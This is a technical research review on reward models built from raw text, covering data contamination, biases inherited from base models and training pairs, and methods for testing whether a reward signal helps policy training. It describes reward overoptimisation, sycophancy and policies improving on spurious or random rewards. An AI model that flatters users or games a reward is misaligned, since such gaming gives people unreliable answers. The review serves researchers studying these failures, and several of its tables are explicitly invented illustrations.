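Contamination also weakens the fresh half of the data in the invented example. A would settle at 56% instead of 55% if the model itself had written 24% of the supposedly fresh text, at 60% if it had written 50%, and at 81% if it had written 90%. Model-written text on the real web comes from many models with different tendencies, and it is unclear whether such a mixture causes the same decline as a single model's text.

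### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The simplest precaution is to train only on text known to predate widely used chatbots. Visokay and colleagues estimate that there was almost no AI text before 2022, so such a corpus should be almost clean. Dating individual pages is difficult, since Pew Research Center reports that only 10 to 15% of pages in a crawl have a publication date. Old crawls avoid this problem, because a page that Common Crawl saved in 2021 cannot be newer than that. However, the corpus would contain nothing about later events. To cover them, a developer could add recent pages from .edu and .gov sites, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 6% of pages contain AI text, compared with about 30% on .com sites.

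Provenance records list each text's source and the models that wrote, rewrote, scored or selected it. Dolezal and colleagues argue for cryptographic proof of human origin on the web, because detectors fail on short texts and may become less reliable, but they do not test such a system. Records are easier to keep inside a laboratory, and some evidence suggests they would help. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) tried to identify the topic of a teacher model's bias from datasets with every explicit reference to that bias removed. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew which model was the teacher and 0.46 when they did not.

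Keeping a fixed share of human text in every round has the strongest support, from both the proofs about selection and the image experiments. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also derives threshold weights for newly collected real data above which collapse does not occur. The threshold depends on the model and the selection, so this work does not give a single percentage. Human text also offers limited protection against sabotage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image generator from people who deliberately chose bad outputs.

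The evidence for using a judge from another model family is mostly indirect. Subliminal learning is weaker between different base models, and a judge from another family is less likely to share the policy's tendencies. But families trained on similar web text can share preferences, and biases sometimes transfer between families when the data contains faint traces of meaning. Changing families can also lower quality, as Malik and colleagues found when the reward model and the policy had different base models. A developer could test the approach directly by training two copies of a policy, one with a judge from its own family and one with a judge from another, and comparing traits that neither judge was supposed to reward.

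Tracking diversity in every round can reveal a loop early, but the choice of measure matters. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the average similarity of generated texts and performance. A large change can also produce only a small drop in an overall score. In the invented example, entropy falls only from 0.69 to 0.58 over five rounds, while B loses almost half of its share. It is more informative to count specific features, such as refusals or reassuring endings, in both the sampled and the selected outputs, because the difference between the two counts shows the judge's preference after a single round.

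## How preferences inherit bias from texts and base models

Counting the features of selected outputs shows what a judge prefers, but not where the preference came from. A reward model can pick up a bias from the texts that supply its training pairs or from the base model it starts from. If it scores bulleted lists too highly because lists won most of the training pairs, the developer can change the pairs. If the base model already favoured lists, even perfectly balanced pairs may leave the preference in place. Training without human labels removes the annotators' tastes, but the reward model still learns from text that somebody wrote and starts from a base model with its own tendencies.

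### Words of agency and words of communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how the base model influences a reward model's preferences. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The top answers were variations of "Love" for a reward model built on Google's Gemma and of "Freedom" for one built on Meta's Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

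To find out whether this was a general pattern, they tested ten reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring every token for every version would have taken too much computing, so they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. They used 263 words from one dictionary, which separates words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), from words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

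For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if a high rank reflects approval. The effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.40 to 0.43. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is larger than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

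On average, both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The other dictionary covers five kinds of moral concern. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care clearly reversed for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher for the best thing also ranked them higher for the worst. A higher rank for "loyalty" as both the best and the worst thing probably doesn't indicate approval of loyalty.

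This comparison also confounds model family with size, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and all the Llama-based ones have 8 billion or fewer.

### Treating two models as a reward

If the base models are responsible, the same difference should appear before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

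They then applied the identity behind DPO, which turns a policy and its reference model into a reward. Nothing in the algebra requires one model to come from the other. With Gemma as the reference and Llama as the policy, the implicit reward for an answer y to a prompt x is, apart from scale and a term for the prompt,

log π_Llama(y | x) − log π_Gemma(y | x)

This is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama if someone trained Gemma on it with a penalty for drift.

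The raw difference gives too much importance to rare tokens. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama scores 6.9, though neither model would ever write it. If "Freedom" has a probability of 0.1 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama, it scores only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

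weighted score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. The junk token now scores 0.000003 and "Freedom" 0.48. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score put all ten at the top when they compared the copy with the original.

Among the 85,517 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest on the "greatest thing" question and "Love" scored second lowest, just above the symbol that starts bold type. Gemma therefore differed more in how often it put its answer in bold than in how often it chose "Love". Several other high-scoring tokens were fragments such as "Un" and "Cur". But Christian and colleagues compared 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one. The gap generally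 grew with model size, so the mismatch in size among the ten reward models cannot explain it.

### How much preference data it takes

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same data and settings for each base model. With 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed early in training as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The ranks settled about a third of the way through, but a gap remained.

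They repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection and added a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. They also scored two reward models from other developers.

| Reward models compared | Training pairs | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | Up to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remains |
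| Llama and Gemma, with regularisation | Over 630,000 | Remains, and is large |

The number of pairs mattered much more than their source. The Qwen-based model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and training did not narrow its gap. The regularised models kept the part of the base model that generates text, and their training penalised any loss of that ability. This may also preserve the base model's values, though Christian and colleagues say that testing this would take a targeted experiment. The same question applies to methods that add a next-token loss to the preference loss, including those used by Askell and colleagues and in CodePMP.

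These results have several limits. The answers were one word long, and the training runs tracked only two dimensions of value. A developer might need more than 100,000 pairs to even out a dozen dimensions at once. Christian and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, on models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the gap. Their earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but it remains unclear how a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" affects a 300-word reply about a job application. They expect this preference to shape the policies that developers train with these reward models, but they did not train any policies to check.

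### From a slight tilt in the data to a firm preference

Training pairs can pass on their own biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair.

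The four reward models tested were all trained on the Skywork collection. On average, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15%. Both the models and the judges strongly preferred lists, so a strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, barely above chance.

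Even such a small tilt can produce a firm preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model can match the 54.4% by adding log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, to the score of any answer with jargon. This bonus changes nothing when one answer is clearly better, since the scores may then differ by several points, but it decides every comparison between answers that differ only in jargon. A policy in training often produces groups of very similar rollouts, and GRPO can then turn a bonus of 0.18 into a full-sized advantage. These percentages therefore need careful interpretation, because they measure how often a feature wins but not by how much.

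The study doesn't prove that the data caused the preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the training labels favoured lists and jargon, but they don't report this for vagueness, where the models disagreed with people just as much. Part of the preference for vagueness may have come from the base models, which they did not test separately.

Pairs from raw text can have such tilts too, as the longer winning replies in forum data show.

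### Whose opinions the texts contain

Opinions are harder to balance than surface features because people disagree about what balance would be. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify samples of English training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
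|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning on example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine in ten documents were neutral, and most of these had no political content. In tests on labelled documents, the classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

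Ceron and colleagues also compared the stances in the data with those the models expressed on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most of the base models. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation does not prove that the documents caused the models' stances, although training a model to fit text should have this effect.

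There is some evidence that the lean carries over to reward models. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three existing reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models on facts instead of human preferences, so that true statements would score above false ones. They used four datasets and Pythia base models of three sizes. Left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, even though the researchers had removed the few political examples from the training data. To test whether wording could explain the result, they also trained a simple model of word sequences. It showed a similar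 lean on only one of the four datasets, and they leave the cause open.

The base model is a plausible source of the lean. Pythia was pretrained on The Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the pretraining corpora above. However, neither group of researchers traced the lean from the corpus through the base model to the reward model. "Bias" may also be the wrong word on some topics, such as climate, where the lean was strong but one side's statements may be closer to the scientific consensus. On taxation, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

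*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines which groups of people reward models agree with. Seven reward models scored the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, and the worst was with some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

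This order may partly reflect how Elle converted the scores. If a reward model scores two answers 0.2 and 0, the conversion gives 55% and 45%. If another model's scores are ten times larger, the ranking is the same but the conversion gives 88% and 12%. A reward model with a narrow range of scores therefore appears nearly undecided, which makes it resemble groups whose members disagree more than groups with firm shared views. Three of the seven models also came from the same developer.

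There is even less evidence about languages other than English. Ceron and colleagues removed non-English documents, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used only English questions, so their results cannot show how a reward model built mostly from English text would score an answer in Swahili.

### What a continuation reward favours on a contested question

Training with in-batch negatives raises a continuation's score when it is more common after its prefix than elsewhere. On a contested question, the ideal score therefore favours the view with the largest proportional increase after the prefix, which isn't always the majority view.

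Suppose 70% of the passages about rent caps in a corpus support the caps, 30% oppose them, and the passages are otherwise alike. The table shows the ideal preference for three prefixes.

| Where the prefix comes from | Continuations in favour | Continuations against | Probability that the score prefers "in favour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page with a neutral question | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Tenants' blog | 90% | 10% | 79% |
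| Landlords' newsletter | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The majority view gets no advantage after the neutral question, because it is just as common among the negatives. After the other two prefixes, the view that readers of those pages would expect scores higher. A user who begins with "As a landlord, I wonder whether rent caps work" would probably get the landlords' answer, and one who begins with "As a tenant" would get the opposite. In a chatbot this would be sycophancy, even though no annotator had rewarded it.

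The choice of negatives can change this result. If all the negatives came from the same tenants' blog, 90% of them would favour rent caps too, and the preference would return to 50%. The unadjusted probabilities that Li, Xu and colleagues use as a reward have no such correction, so after the neutral question they would favour the majority view by 70 to 30. These are predictions from the formula, and a reward model trained only briefly may not match them.

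### Whether rewards from raw text are less biased

Fan and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that raw text could lead to "potentially less biased reward modeling pipelines". Their experiments don't test this, because they measure only accuracy on RewardBench and on tasks with checkable answers. Even ToxiGen, the task about hateful statements, does not show whose opinions or values the reward model favours.

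Deriving preference signals from next-token prediction data avoids the habits of annotators and judges. Ceron and colleagues also found that the pretraining corpora were less politically lopsided than the preference pairs, with ratios of 1.77 to 2.55 compared with 4.46. Raw text might therefore produce a smaller political lean than existing preference data does, although it would also contain more political material.

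The base model's influence is harder to avoid. Christian and colleagues used ordinary preference data in all their training runs, so we can only infer that their results apply to pairs from raw text. That inference seems fairly safe for Fan and colleagues' reward models, which start from Llama and Qwen and train on mathematical pages, because comparing two continuations of a geometry problem should do little to change how a model scores "Freedom" and "Love". Their largest reward model starts from a Qwen model, and Qwen was the family whose gap did not narrow.

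A broader corpus would contain more passages that bear on values, and training on it could move the base model's preferences towards the views common in those passages. It is reasonable to claim that using raw text removes annotators' biases, but whether the resulting rewards are less biased overall still needs to be tested.

### An audit for inherited bias

A developer could run such a test in four steps:

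1. Make pairs of answers that differ in one feature, using the double rewriting described above. For opinions, use matched statements from both sides, and vary what the prompt reveals about the person asking. Have people judge a sample, because the right preference for a feature is not always zero.
2. Train reward models from two different base models on the same pairs, and test each base model's probabilities before training.
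3. Change the weight of each source in the training pairs and train again.
4. Train a policy with each reward model, then measure the same features in the policy's answers.

Steps 2 and 3 work best together. Suppose an audit measures how much higher a reward model scores an answer in favour of rent caps than a matched answer against them. Since reward models use different scales, the developer divides each difference by the standard deviation of that model's scores. The results might be:

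| | Mostly forum text | Mostly news text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Base model B | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In this invented example, changing the base model moves the result by 0.6 and changing the sources moves it by 0.3, so the developer would do better to look for another base model than to keep adjusting the text. A real experiment would need several random seeds for each combination of base model and sources.

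The audit does not show where the 0.35 average across the four cells comes from. Both base models and both sources may share a lean, so two reward models may agree simply because they inherited the same bias. This is a realistic concern, since Ceron and colleagues found very similar political stances in pretraining corpora they had chosen for their lack of overlap.

The last step is necessary because a bias in the reward model may fade or grow once a policy trains on it, and repeated rounds can amplify even a small one. The policy also starts with its own biases, and Christian and colleagues cite research showing that penalizing drift from the starting model can carry them into the trained policy. The developer should therefore start every run from the same policy and include a control run with an uninformative reward. Answers should be of ordinary length, which would also address the main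 gap in the evidence on agency and communion.

### What is known about reducing the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the most direct remedy for surface features. They took training pairs in which neither response had a feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs together with some ordinary ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The effect varied a lot between features:

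| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The increases make sense because the new pairs always put the feature in the rejected response. This teaches the model to penalize the feature, when indifference, or a moderate preference in the case of lists, would match people better. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the training overcorrected because the models already favored sycophantic answers less than people did, and lists about as much. A developer could also add the feature to some of the chosen responses, in proportions that match human preferences, and should audit every feature again afterwards.

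Prompt instructions look less promising. Elle tried to steer reward models towards particular groups' views by describing those groups in the prompt, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' existing biases. Changing the base model replaces one set of tendencies with another. More preference data narrows the gap between some base models, but this took about 100,000 pairs for Llama and Gemma, and a project that uses raw text because it has few labels may not have that many.

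The obvious remedies for biased source texts are reweighting and filtering, which Christian and colleagues list only as future work. Removing political examples did not remove the political lean in Fulay and colleagues' reward models, so filtering the preference pairs may do little if the base model is the source. Reweighting also requires choosing a target balance. Counting each left-leaning document in The Pile as 0.39 of a document would give the two sides equal total weight, but a developer who did this for every topic would be deciding that climate science and tax policy should both be split evenly.

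## Testing whether the signal is worth using

A bias audit shows which answers a reward favours, but not whether the reward improves anything. Four checks can help determine that: accuracy on held-out pairs, a reward benchmark, best-of-N selection and policy training. It makes sense to run them in this order, from least to most compute. Failing an early check is usually, but not always, a reason to stop. For example, the benefit of POLAR's pretraining appeared mainly in reinforcement learning.

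### Held-out pairs

The developer first sets aside some pairs made by the same method and measures how often the reward model scores the chosen response higher. This takes minutes and catches faulty code or failed training. All pages from a website should go into either the training set or the test set, because they often share text. Some test pages should also be newer than the base model, since a model that has memorised a page can pick its true continuation without judging either response.

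Another useful test is to score the responses without the prompt. If the reward model still picks the chosen response far more than half the time, it is relying on something like length or the style of the model that wrote the response.

High accuracy on held-out pairs shows that the reward model learned the labels, but those labels may not be useful. The image scorer that reached 99% accuracy on captions from different pictures did worse than an untrained model on real preference pairs.

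### What a RewardBench 2 score predicts

RewardBench 2 tests a reward model on comparisons that the model's developer did not make. Its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, with a single policy writing all the answers. Malik and colleagues found the strongest correlation for the benchmark's factuality domain, while its mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding particularly well. The focus and ties domains predicted less because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

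This correlation covers reward models from poor to excellent, so it is less useful for choosing between two with similar scores. The mathematics domain has only 183 prompts, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

For policy training, the score is mainly useful for ruling out poor reward models. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and decent reward models raised it to about 60, the same level as a version trained with DPO. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model had a mismatched base model or when its training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. Other reward benchmarks were no better at predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring model's recipe in their own set-up instead of downloading the model.

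Fan and colleagues trained Llama policies with a web-text reward model built on Qwen, while the competing Skywork models were built on Llama. If the PPO finding also holds for GRPO, the comparison put the web-text signal at a disadvantage.

Benchmarks seem to predict even less when preferences differ between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks for this case. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

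### Best-of-N curves that rise and then fall

Best-of-N selection tests the reward model on the policy's own answers without training the policy. The developer samples one large pool of answers to each question and uses it to plot the accuracy of the reward model's top choice among N answers against N. In a pool of M answers, the one ranked i-th from the bottom by the reward model is the top choice in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(M, N) possible samples of size N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging over all these samples gives a much smoother curve than taking the first N answers.

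The plot should also show the accuracy of a random choice, which is the same at every N, and of a majority vote if the answers are short enough to count matching ones. With a good reward model, the curve rises above both and then levels off. If it rises and then falls, the cause is overoptimisation, in which selecting more strongly for reward makes the true result worse.

A few bad answers with inflated scores are enough to cause this. For example, one answer in 200 might be wrong but score higher than any ordinary answer, perhaps because it repeats a phrase typical of good solutions.

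| N | Accuracy without such an answer in the sample | Chance of at least one | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 2% | 61% |
| 16 | 70% | 8% | 65% |
| 64 | 74% | 27% | 54% |
| 256 | 75% | 72% | 21% |

The average reward of the selected answers rises in every row, so a developer who tracked only the reward would choose N = 256. Testing only up to N = 16 would also miss the problem. The curve is therefore worth extending well beyond the N intended for use, especially before reinforcement learning, which can optimize the reward much more strongly.

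Real curves can have this shape. With the reward model that Fan and colleagues trained without centering, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at a small N and eventually fell below the accuracy of random choice. The CodePMP reward model was also less accurate with 256 answers than with 4.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, made the effect measurable. They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model and used its labels to train other reward models, called proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the result with the gold model at any point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

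R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at exp(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times the divergence. If quality peaks at a divergence of 4, for example, the whole gain is gone by about 30.

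Best-of-N peaked and began to decline at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. A developer can therefore plot accuracy against the average reward as well as against N. If accuracy begins to fall once the reward has risen by a certain amount, a similar rise during policy training is a warning that accuracy may fall there too. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward.

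More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, some with noisy labels, and finds that the highest gold reward gain fits a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. This slow growth matters for raw text, whose main advantage is quantity.

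### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Policy training takes the most compute of any check and is the easiest to misread. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, changing only the rule that decided whether a response earned a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| When a response earns 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
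|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 answers from the original model | 27.1 |
| It matches such a common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information, produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels, but Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with wrong or random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect was much smaller on newer problems. Wrong and random rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

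Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. (One table gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

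The paper's proposed explanation for how a random reward could strengthen a habit is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 0.50 reaches the upper limit at 0.60. A token at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops its rise. The random rewards cancel out on average, but clipping leaves a small push towards what the model already tends to write. In runs without clipping, the gains were no longer reliable.

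Much of the gain was also possible without training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the project, an irrelevant prompt scored 19.4 points higher than Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat a well-prompted version of the original model before anyone claims that the training improved reasoning.

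### Memorised problems, and two replies

The model's training data may also include the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that portion, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the missing text of any problem.

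Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. They conclude that contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, is the main reason for the gains on MATH-500. The evidence of memorisation is very strong, but the arithmetic experiment supports the conclusion less strongly, because long calculations with decimals differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new.

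*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. In its experiments, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping. The paper argues that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss of reward signal for the correct ones is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

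However, that expected loss exactly cancels the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so nothing pushes the model towards correct answers. The formula can explain why strong models suffer less, but not why they improve. Their main evidence against contamination is that a version of Llama trained on a reasoning model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in one run, but Chen and colleagues note that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on that test.

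Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that contamination is not the full explanation. They used synthetic arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one after 5 billion further tokens of curated text. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of answers.

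| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The answers and rewards were the same for both checkpoints in each row, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Synthetic problems rule out memorised answers, but the curated text may still have made the later checkpoint familiar with this type of problem. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and its best run reached 80.0%, although the 16 runs in that group gained only 4.5 points on average. Results varied so much between runs that a single run could have been very misleading.

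*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes the cause as an open question. The explanations are partly compatible, since a model could have memorised some answers and also have a useful habit that training strengthens. Under either explanation, the gain shows little about the reward.

### Why signals from web text are especially exposed

Popular benchmark problems appear on homework sites, in forums and in code repositories, often with full solutions, so a corpus of mathematical web pages probably contains some of them. A reward model trained on those pages can learn to recognise the published solution, which raises its best-of-N accuracy on that benchmark without making it better at judging new solutions.

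Removing such pages from the reward model's training data isn't enough, because the base model's pretraining data may also have included them. Fan and colleagues tested on MATH500, and their larger reward models start from Qwen2.5, the family in which Wu and colleagues found the contamination. These reward models may therefore have memorised some of the solutions before they were trained on any web pages from the new corpus. This doesn't show that memorisation caused the gains, particularly as the policies were Llama models.

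A developer can search the corpus for passages that overlap with the test problems. Even when the pretraining data is secret, a developer can give the base model partial problems to see whether it can complete them, as Wu and colleagues did. The safest option is to use problems written after the base model's training cutoff or generated by a program. Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2's prompts for overlap with twenty common tests, but the benchmark has been public since 2025, so newer corpora may contain it.

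### The controls a policy-training test needs

All the runs should start from the same policy checkpoint and use the same prompts, number of steps and final test. The table lists the controls needed to interpret a gain.

| Control | What a comparable result would mean |
|---|---|
| Untrained reward model, with the same base model and a random scoring layer | Training on the text added little |
| Random reward | The training procedure itself raised the score |
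| Next-token training on the same text, with the same compute | The text helped, but the comparisons did not |
| Reward model trained on a small set of human-labelled pairs | The signal saves only the cost of those labels |

The untrained reward model is the hardest to beat of the controls that use no labels. It produced up to 86% of the gain in Fan and colleagues' tests. Its scoring layer differs with every random seed, so the comparison needs more than one untrained model.

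A developer can create the random reward by shuffling the real rewards among the rollouts for each prompt. This keeps the spread of the rewards, which affects GRPO's updates, but breaks the link between a rollout's reward and its content.

Next-token training should get as much compute as the method uses in total, including for generating any text and scoring every pair. The test should also use a policy that next-token training doesn't damage, unlike the reasoning model in the RPT comparison.

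Comparing a corpus signal with human-labelled pairs shows how much money the signal saves. At $1.30 each, 1,000 pairs cost $1,300, so a signal that only matches their performance saves its developer $1,300 minus the cost of building it. A few hundred more labelled pairs, drawn from the kind of questions real users ask, provide a test that does not depend on any public benchmark.

The developer should repeat each experiment with several seeds, report the average, and choose checkpoints using separate validation problems. The original policy should also have a good prompt.

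### A result that disappears

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on web mathematics and uses it to train a policy. The developer tests the policy on a public benchmark and on newly written problems. These invented results are averages over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs:

| Training | Public benchmark | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a good prompt | 42% | 30% |
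| Next-token training, same text and compute | 46% | 31% |
| Random reward | 50% | 30% |
| Reward model trained on web text | 55% | 33% |
| Reward model trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs | 60% | 37% |
| Untrained reward model | 54% | 33% |

The web-text signal looks strong if we ignore the last row. It adds 13 points on the public benchmark, which is 9 more than next-token training adds and 72% of the gain from human labels. It also helps on new problems, where the random reward has no effect.

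But the untrained reward model adds 12 of those 13 points and does equally well on the new problems. With five runs each, the standard error of a difference is about 1.3 points, so the 1-point lead could easily be chance. The human-labelled reward model beats the untrained one by 6 points on the public benchmark and 4 on the new problems, so the test can detect a better reward.

The developer should buy human labels rather than train policies with this web-text reward model or pay for a larger version of it. The 12 points from the untrained model are also worth investigating, since the policy may only have learned to finish its answers within the length limit, which ordinary fine-tuning could teach more cheaply. Before abandoning the text, the developer could still fine-tune the web-text reward model on the same 1,000 human pairs, which is inexpensive. If policies trained with the fine-tuned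 model score clearly above 60% and 37%, the text is still useful as preparation for human labels.
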